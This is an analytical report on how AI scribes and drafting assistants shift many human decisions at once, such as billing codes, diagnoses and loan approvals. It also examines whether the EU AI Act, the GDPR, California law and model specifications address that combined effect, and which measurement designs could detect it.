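| Evidence | If the old notes left out real problems | If the new notes are inflated |
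|---|---|---|
| Recordings of visits without a scribe | Support a higher level than the physician billed | Support the level billed |
| Recordings of visits with a scribe | Support the level billed | Support a lower level |
| Charts of patients with an added diagnosis | Contain matching test results or treatment | Often contain neither |
| Later health of those patients | Similar to that of patients with the same diagnosis in older records | Closer to that of patients without the diagnosis |

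Both explanations could be partly true. If just under 20% of the anemia cases recorded in the audited hospital system were valid, the valid cases would make up about 4.7% of maternity admissions. That is more than the 2.9% the system had recorded in 2022, so the old records may have missed some real cases while the new ones included many false ones.

A diagnosis can also be correct but make no difference to the patient. According to Bot Mutiny, the health economist Christopher Whaley told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some "clinically just don't really matter". The Peterson Health Technology Institute notes that more intensive coding raises costs even if accurate. On this view, the problem is the prices, which insurers set when physicians recorded less.

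Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that the two scribes in the UCLA trial improved some measures of burnout but produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Physicians may not catch them all, since most missed dangerous errors in drafted messages to patients. The inaccuracies could make a bill too low or too high. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study in which clinicians with scribes spent slightly less time on documentation, although their notes were longer. They may have checked each sentence less carefully, or they may just have typed less.

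Some insurers have acted without waiting for better evidence. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Cuts like this can also affect physicians who have never used an AI scribe. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that practices without these tools, which are more often small, rural or independent, could lose income without having gained from AI.

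### A change in what the hospital believes

A diagnosis stays in the patient's record after the insurer has paid. The next clinician reads it, and the hospital counts it when estimating how many patients have a condition. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study at Texas Oncology in which scribes increased the number of diagnoses documented per visit from 3.0 to 4.1. If that happened across a health system, its records would show over a third more diagnoses per visit, even if nobody's health had changed.

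This could help patients. A colleague about to prescribe a drug that harms the kidneys may now see a kidney problem that a busy physician used to leave out of the note. Dai and colleagues suggest that more complete records could lead to earlier treatment of chronic conditions.

False diagnoses would do the opposite. The director of the maternity ward in the audited system would see anemia diagnoses rise from 2.9% to 23.5% of admissions in two years. She might reasonably conclude that many more women were losing dangerous amounts of blood, and could order more blood or investigate her surgeons. Even if every signed note were accurate and the old records had simply missed earlier cases, she would be wrong to think that anemia had increased.

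Researchers can make a similar mistake. Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for how sick patients were using a score based on conditions recorded over the previous year. If scribes add conditions to the record, patients will appear sicker at later visits, and the adjustment could hide part of the scribes' effect on billing.

According to Niasse, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association said that hospitals were also using AI to find secondary conditions in existing patient files. If a physician once approved a doubtful diagnosis of anemia, it could therefore reappear as part of the patient's history at her next admission.

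## Do rules on human oversight cover the combined effect?

Rules on human oversight mostly require that a person can check and overrule an AI system in a given case. As written, neither EU law nor California's recent law on AI-drafted police reports would have required the lending office to notice that its approval rate had risen from 50% to 53%. Someone could have worked out the increase from records kept under some of these rules.

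### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems meant to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Some duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and others on the *deployer*, the organization that uses it. Suppose for now that the lending office is in the EU and its assistant counts as high-risk.

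Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation and stop it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation". The approval rate in the lending office rose even though every officer already had the power to disregard or reverse the output.

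The monitoring part is broader because it doesn't limit overseers to one output at a time. A supervisor could count approvals every month and call it oversight under Article 14. But the article directs her toward "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and accurate summaries may not show any of these. It also aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and three hundred extra loans hardly amount to such a risk unless they go mostly to some groups of applicants and not others.

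Article 14 names automation bias, the only cognitive bias in the Act. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of this bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many files an officer must finish in a day.

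Awareness may not help much, since warnings did not reduce the shift in opinions in the essay experiments. And an officer who reads both the file and an accurate summary is not obviously relying too much on the assistant.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Its monitoring would therefore depend largely on what the vendor wrote. If the instructions required the office to compare approval rates with and without the assistant, it would have to do so, and would probably find the rise. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring anyone to notice it. If the instructions covered only reports of inaccurate summaries, the office would have nothing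 to report.

To meet this monitoring duty, banks and other regulated financial institutions need only comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is short for this purpose. The office decides about 5,000 borderline cases in that time. Even if officers had handled a random half of them without the assistant, the office would have had only about a 56% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference. The logs also might not include the officers' decisions.

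Article 72 makes providers responsible for monitoring their systems after sale. The text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires them to collect and analyze data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. A provider with twenty lenders as customers is better placed than any of them to spot a tendency they all share. But the analysis is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider may never learn which loans its customers approved. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans. It could use the template to ask about customers' decisions, but Article 72 doesn't require it to.

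### Which drafting assistants fall outside the high-risk rules

Most office drafting falls outside the high-risk category. The category covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and specified uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. An assistant that writes newsletters or product proposals is outside all eight areas.

Even within those areas, the Act exempts some systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four grounds for exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasoning and register the system. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate,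 for example, their health, reliability or economic situation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of where the line falls. Several concern case handlers who decide on public benefits:

| What the assistant does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefits | High-risk |
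| Answers legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
| Flags applications for a person to investigate | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Summarizes medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
| Transcribes and summarizes an interview that the case handler attended | Exempt, if the case handler can check the summary |
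| Looks for patterns in completed eligibility decisions | May qualify for exemption |

Assistants that make recommendations are high-risk, while those that only summarize are usually exempt because such systems typically do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. That is plausible for a single file, but the invented office's assistant only summarizes, and it changed the outcome of a net 300 decisions a year. A provider that knew this would struggle to claim the exemption, since the Commission wants it interpreted narrowly and in light of the reason for it. But the provider does not have to run the comparison that would reveal the effect.

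The Commission does not let a provider take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to approve its output. But the case handler's review is part of the justification for exempting summaries. Reviewing each output can therefore release an assistant from the high-risk duties on logging and monitoring, even though those duties would be more useful than review for finding a small shared bias.

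It is less clear whether the lending office's assistant would be exempt. Its closest match is the summary of medical reports. However, "short but clean" is a judgment about an applicant's repayment record, and a regulator could argue that a system producing such judgments evaluates the applicant's economic situation. That would be profiling, so the assistant could not be exempt.

Assistants that polish text can also be exempt. An officer might write a refusal and ask the assistant to make it clearer, which is allowed as long as the rewrite doesn't change the applicant's position. This test concerns the applicant and the decision, so it might not cover the tendency of AI rewrites to make writers sound surer than they were.

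Many employees use a general-purpose assistant instead of one built for lending or benefits. The European Commission's chapter on general principles treats such an assistant as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses only in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. An employer that adapts a general assistant to recommend loan decisions may take on the provider's duties.

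One of the exemptions could help an organization find a combined effect. Software that searches completed decisions for unusual patterns can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not evaluate individual staff and a person properly reviews what it finds. The lending office could probably use such software to track its approval rate without much legal burden, but it doesn't have to.

These classifications may still change. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission published the draft on May 19 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

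### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in the eight areas. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed that start to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. The amendments did not postpone Article 72, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates.

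If a system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged lending assistant bought in early 2027 without taking on the new duties, though assistants rarely stay unchanged for long.

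The amendments also let providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, this permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

One duty already covers ordinary drafting assistants. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's *AI literacy*, meaning how well staff understand the systems they use, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A course on the limits of AI would satisfy the spirit of this rule, but an officer who took it would not learn from it that her colleagues were all approving slightly more loans.

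### When relying on a score makes the score the decision

EU data protection law can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited how far organizations can avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on every case.

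In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

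The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

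Automated decisions of this kind are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. The person has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, she can also contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The ruling was about a numerical score, so applying it to an assistant's written recommendation extends it. The same reasoning could apply to an office where officers refuse nearly everyone the assistant advises them to refuse. Their signatures would then not be enough to make the decisions human ones. Someone would have to examine many cases to prove this, because a single refusal that follows a recommendation may only mean that both were right.

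But the ruling would not help with the 300 approvals, because the test is whether an output carries great weight in individual cases. A slightly favorable summary carries a little weight in every case, but it doesn't determine any officer's decision, and in most cases the officer would have decided the same way without it. A regulator also wouldn't learn much by measuring how often officers agree with the assistant, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether approvals have gone up or down.

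### Green's objection, and the case for a named person

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveys 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that such requirements can do harm. He says the policies assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence is against this. An agency can then justify adopting a flawed tool by saying that a person will check its output. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

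Green has remained skeptical. He told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

His alternative, *institutional oversight*, has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews this justification democratically, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved.

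If the lending office were a public agency, Green's proposal would make the institution, rather than the officer, responsible for showing that oversight works, and the institution could find the 300 approvals. The agency would need evidence that having an officer read every summary is effective, which it could get from a trial with and without the assistant. However, a trial of a few hundred cases would probably miss a three-point lean, and approval before adoption doesn't protect against a lean introduced by a later update to the model. Green's proposal also concerns governments, so it would not cover private lenders, hospitals or publishers.

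There are still good reasons to keep a named person responsible for each case. Review catches some faults, even if it misses many. The physician who deleted an AI's dietary advice and asked whether the patient might be pregnant made a correction that no annual audit could have made in time. An applicant who thinks the office has misread her file needs somebody who can look at it again and change the answer. And if nobody has to sign, an organization can more easily blame the software, which is the evasion that worries Green.

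Under Green's two stages, an agency could keep individual review if it had evidence that the review worked. Individual review becomes a problem when an officer's signature on each file is also supposed to make her responsible for the total. She can fairly be held responsible for a wrong income figure in a file she approved, but not for a three-point rise that she had about a 9% chance of detecting in her own yearly figures. The AI Act lets deployers organize oversight as they like, so an office could make one person responsible for the totals and the rest for their own files, but the Act doesn't require this.

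### Weekly samples and stored drafts

A regulator could also phase out the check on each output. Suppose a state lets an AI write new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them, and from then on they check only a weekly sample. The AI is an assistant for the first 100 patients and acts without prior approval after that.

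The early stages can reveal only fairly common errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be 37%.

Physicians who check samples lose the chance to stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, which may be acceptable for acne creams but would be much less so for heart drugs. But sampling also produces a regular series of cases that somebody could count. If physicians looked at 20 cases a week, they would see 1,040 in a year. Suppose doctors would normally choose the stronger of two creams for half of these patients and the AI chose it for 53%. Anyone who knew the 50% figure and counted the year's sample would have about a 49% chance of detecting the difference. A reviewer who only asked whether each prescription was acceptable would not detect it, because both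 creams would be acceptable.

California requires a human check on each output and also a record of how it was produced. Its Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, covers police reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. Each report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are correct. The police agency must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and what audio or video footage, if any, went into the draft.

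With these records, a researcher could measure patterns that aren't visible in a single report. Suppose an AI tends to write that people "fled" when the footage shows them walking away. In one report, the word may look like an officer's reasonable description. Across 5,000 drafts, a researcher could count how often the word appears, how often the footage supports it and how often officers remove it. The researcher could also use the disclosures to compare reports written with and without AI, although officers may prefer to use AI for simple incidents, which would distort the comparison. The law requires agencies to keep the material but does not require them to analyze it.

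If a similar law covered the lending office, its files would contain thousands of summaries with the words "short but clean" beside the officers' final notes. Comparing the two would show that officers rarely changed the phrase, but not that it had led to 300 more approvals. To find that out, the office would have to give a sample of old files to officers who had not seen them, some with the stored summaries and some without, and compare their decisions. It could do this years later, even after the vendor had replaced the model, but only if someone had kept the summaries.

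## What can an organization do about it?

An organization can change how its staff use the assistant, so that any bias in it influences them less, and it can measure how the assistant affects the organization's decisions across many cases. Warnings did not reduce the shift in opinions in the essay experiments, although warning staff would be easier than either approach. Evidence on these two approaches comes mostly from experiments and reanalyzed data, not from working offices.

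### Collecting human and AI judgments separately

Usually an officer reads the assistant's recommendation and then decides. In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers calculated what the procedure would have decided by pairing up people who had worked without AI. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points,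 and by about 4.5 points overall.

The gain came from cases where the AI and the first person disagreed:

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, who has not seen it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The tree did better because the AI was right in most disagreements, not because the tree protected people against bad advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the advice.

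The tree also needs people who can do the task. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 51% of the time, and the tree did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations. The tree improved on AI advice most when the second person was a strong performer, and did slightly worse than AI advice when the second person was a weak one.

An earlier paper by the same group gives a formula for the tree's accuracy. If a person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability:

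pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. For *p* = 70% and *q* = 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. It uses 1.38 people per case on average, while the vote uses 2.42 if the third person votes only to break ties.

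In practice, errors overlap, which reduces the gain. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that, across six datasets, the tree beat the three-person vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points with 28–44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, so an organization that cared only about average accuracy on these tasks would let the AI decide. The paper's case for keeping people involved rests largely on accountability and public trust.

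The tree does not remove an AI's bias either. Suppose each officer in the lending office independently approves half of the borderline applications, and the AI approves a share *a*. The tree approves an application if the first officer and the AI both approve it, which happens with probability 0.5*a*. They disagree half the time, and the second officer then approves half of those cases. The tree's approval rate is therefore:

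0.5a + 0.25

If the AI approves 56%, the office approves 53%, the same rise as before. But the office would now have both an officer's unaided answer and the AI's answer for each of its 10,000 cases. Anyone who counted them would find that officers approve 50% and the AI 56%.

This record takes staff time. In the ten datasets, the tree required a second person in 22–49% of cases, which would mean 2,200 to 4,900 extra judgments a year for the lending office. The first officer would also have to read the file without the assistant's summary and could use the assistant only afterward, to draft the letter. The procedure suits decisions with two possible answers, as in most of the tests, but it is less clear how to apply it to a strategy memo.

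An office could save time by asking people about only part of each case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigor of the evidence. AI models scored all ten aspects of 3,408 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Adding human judgments on only three aspects to these scores let a statistical model predict the papers' average review scores almost as well as adding human judgments on all ten.

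The researchers chose the three by looking for aspects on which human judgments help predict the final score and vary in ways the AI's scores don't capture. An aspect that the AI always scores one point too high needs little human attention under this rule, because the statistical model can subtract the point. This correction works only if the office has past cases that people judged in full, and only while the AI's error stays the same.

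The result may be optimistic because a language model extracted reviewers' views on each of the three aspects from old reviews. The people who wrote those reviews had considered the whole paper, and nobody had asked them about the three aspects.

### Recording a view before seeing the assistant's

A less demanding procedure needs only one officer, who reads the file and records a provisional decision and the main reason for it before looking at the assistant's recommendation. The officer may then revise the decision.

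In some of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, including those on deepfakes and rearrests, people answered before seeing the AI's answer. The reanalysis suggests a drawback to this order, because people often kept their first answer when the AI disagreed and was right. Someone who has recorded an answer may be even more reluctant to change it. Answering first also doesn't fully protect people's judgment, because in Glickman and Sharot's experiment they still gradually absorbed the AI's bias.

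Even so, the first answers are useful data. Suppose the lending office's officers change 700 refusals to approvals after seeing the assistant's summary, and 400 approvals to refusals. Each change may be sensible, but together they add 300 approvals. Comparing the same officer's answers on the same file also takes far fewer cases than comparing separate groups. With changes in these proportions, about 960 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift, compared with about 8,700 for two separate groups.

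People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without AI, so the office could have officers reconsider a random share of files without the assistant and subtract the net change in those files. Officers' first answers could also drift over the years as they learn the assistant's habits, and comparing first and final answers would miss that drift.

If recording a first view adds three minutes to each case, 10,000 cases a year will take an extra 500 hours. Officers in a hurry might also enter "approve" without reading the file so that they can open the summary. Asking them for a reason as well makes it harder to do this.

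### Varying the assistant

Doshi and Hauser found that story ideas from GPT-4 made different writers' stories more alike. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2026) suspected that this happened because everybody's ideas came from the same prompt. They repeated the experiment with ideas from ten AI personas, which were detailed descriptions of imaginary authors with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking. One was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean.

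Each persona, running on GPT-4o, wrote 30 plots for an adventure on another planet. On an embedding scale where 100 means identical, plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for 30 plots from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt.

Wan and Kalman then randomly assigned people to write a story alone, with the option of one plot from the pool, or with the option of up to five. They measured how close each of the 97 stories they analyzed was to its group's average.

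| | Similarity to the group's average, writing alone | Change with one AI idea | Change with up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, one prompt | 90.0 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Wan and Kalman, ten personas | 90.6 | −0.49 | −0.36 |

The small decreases with the personas could be due to chance, and the experiment had only a 55% probability of detecting effects of that size. But a rough 95% interval for the one-idea group, calculated from the published figures, runs from −1.4 to 0.4, which excludes a rise as large as Doshi and Hauser's. In one analysis, stories by people with one AI idea were significantly more varied than stories by people without AI, although a more cautious version found no significant difference.

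Wan and Kalman gave no group ideas from the ordinary prompt, so the comparison is between two experiments with different participants and different versions of GPT-4. Their paper also covers only the variety of the stories, not whether the personas' ideas improved the stories as much as the original ideas did.

Personas are easy to try, since an organization only has to write the instructions. The hospital that asks twenty department heads about a new admissions system could give each head's assistant a different viewpoint, such as that of a night nurse, an electrician or a patient who speaks no English, and one of the assistants might then mention the backup generators.

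Buying assistants from several vendors costs more, and it may add less variety than expected because different vendors' models share many of their errors. Before signing a second contract, an organization could give both assistants 50 old files whose problems it already knows and count the problems that only one of them finds. If there are hardly any, the second assistant would add little variety.

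Variety is less desirable in casework, where two applicants with similar files should get similar treatment. The lending office could still vary one detail at random. If the assistant ended half of its summaries on the applicant's strength ("short but clean") and half on the weakness ("clean but short"), the order would no longer favor applicants overall. The office could also measure how much the order matters by comparing approval rates between the two halves. Chance would still slightly help or hurt individual applicants, and the method works only for a bias that somebody already suspects.

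### Measuring across cases

To find a bias that nobody has suspected, an organization needs a comparison group of cases handled without the assistant. In the lending office, the case system could randomly assign each application to be handled with or without the assistant before anyone opens the file. If the office withheld the assistant from a fifth of its 10,000 cases a year, it would have about a 67% chance of detecting a three-point shift within one year and a 92% chance within two. Withholding it from half the cases would raise the first-year chance to about 85%. If the assistant saves 15 minutes per case, withholding it from a fifth adds 500 hours of work a year.

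The office should compare cases by what the system assigned, even when an officer did something else. Otherwise, officers who save the assistant for difficult files would distort the result. The measured effect also shrinks when officers don't follow the assignments. If officers used the assistant in only half the cases where it was allowed, a six-point effect in the cases where they used it would look like three points overall. Some officers may also use a chatbot on cases assigned to go without one, as many reviewers did at ICML despite the ban.

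For each case, the office would store the assistant's draft, the model version, the instructions it ran on, the officer's final note and the decision. If the two groups' approval rates differ, these records help explain why. Someone could look for wording common in the drafts but rare in notes that officers wrote themselves, then test its effect on approvals by changing it at random.

The office needs a separate check on how much its officers' judgments vary. Every few months, it could give the same 100 files to two officers working separately, with the assistant for half of the files, and count how often they disagree with and without it. When the officers in the earlier two-file example went from an even split to 90 against 10, the chance that two of them would disagree about a file fell from about 50% to 18%. The office could also list the reasons in each pair of notes to see whether officers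 now give fewer distinct reasons.

Changes in the officers' own judgment are harder to measure, because people who use the assistant most days may judge cases the same way without it. The office could introduce the assistant to one team at a time, in random order. Until the last team gets it, all the teams could judge the same sample of old files without using it. If teams that have used the assistant for a year approve more of those files than teams that have never had it, the officers' own standards have probably changed. A small office may have too few teams for this to work.

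The measurement needs repeating whenever the assistant changes, which can happen several times a year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company began rolling out a new model in ChatGPT on July 9 and revised its guidelines for model behavior on August 18 and October 29. An office that pooled a year's cases could be averaging results from several different assistants.

Before switching, the office can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred stored files and compare the drafts. This takes hours instead of months because no officer has to decide anything. It can show whether the new version more often ends on an applicant's strengths, but not whether officers will approve more applications as a result. The office has to start a new comparison to find that out.

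### Why last year's figures are a poor baseline

Comparing this year's approval rate with last year's would be easier, but the applicants, rules and staff may also have changed. Stronger applicants can make the assistant appear to have raised approvals, and weaker ones can hide a real effect. For example, weaker applicants might have lowered the rate from 50% to 47% without the assistant, but its three-point lean toward approval keeps the rate at 50%. The office then sees no change and concludes that the assistant is harmless.

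An organization that can't assign cases at random could borrow the design of Holmgren and colleagues' study of AI scribes. It would compare the change at a branch that has the assistant with the change at a branch that doesn't have it yet, provided both followed similar trends before the first one got it.

### Is the shift an improvement?

A randomized comparison can show that the assistant added approvals, but not whether the office should want them. For loans, repayment partly answers this. Suppose that for every 10,000 borderline applications, the office approves 5,000 without the assistant, and 4,500 of those borrowers repay. With the assistant, it approves 5,300, and 4,710 repay. The overall repayment rate falls only from 90% to 88.9%, but the 300 added loans bring only 210 added repayments, a rate of 70%. If the office loses money on any group of loans with a repayment rate below 85%,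 it should not want the added loans.

The office can do this calculation without knowing which 300 applicants were the extra ones, because it needs only the totals for each group. But if it split one year's 10,000 cases evenly, the figure of 210 would have a margin of error of about 195, so the office would need several years of cases for a useful estimate.

If there is no later outcome to check decisions against, the office could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of files slowly, without using the assistant or seeing the original decision, and see which group's decisions are closer to theirs. It should choose the standard before anyone knows which way the assistant shifts decisions, because people who know may prefer a standard that justifies the result. It should also check who benefits, because a rise in approvals that goes only to applicants who write fluently is a different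 policy from one that goes to everybody.

If the shift is an improvement, the office can adopt it openly as policy. If not, the office can change the assistant's instructions and measure again.

### What developers promise, and whether models comply

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models addresses the problem of combined influence when it lists scale and correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so the copies make similar choices and consistent mistakes compound.

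OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* (February 2025) said models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves." In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

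These commitments leave much to the organizations that deploy the models. The new guidance on human agency is a default, and under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users and companies building on a model could override many defaults. A lender's instructions could introduce a lean that the developer did not intend.

The documents also describe goals more than current behavior. OpenAI calls the Spec a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The company acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

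In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how closely OpenAI's models follow such a document, using 596 short conversations, each with a description of what would count as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and two later models in 84% and 87%. OpenAI ran the test and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade it. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.

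*SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that Anthropic's models were the most compliant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Claude's constitution at the time. But these scores depend on the grader. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against both companies' documents and against financial rules, then had AI models from other companies regrade the same answers. The models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* also finds significant gaps in the evidence that models follow their specifications.

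A higher compliance score would help only a little against a combined effect, because these tests grade one response at a time, as per-output review does. A model could pass every test and still slant a million summaries in the same direction.

A developer could test for this by having a model summarize 1,000 files with evenly balanced strengths and weaknesses, then counting how often the summary ends on a strength. To learn whether the lean affects decisions, it would have to randomly assign people different versions of the summaries. Developers could also report changes in these measurements with each release and keep the previous version available for a few months, so customers have time to run their own comparison before switching.
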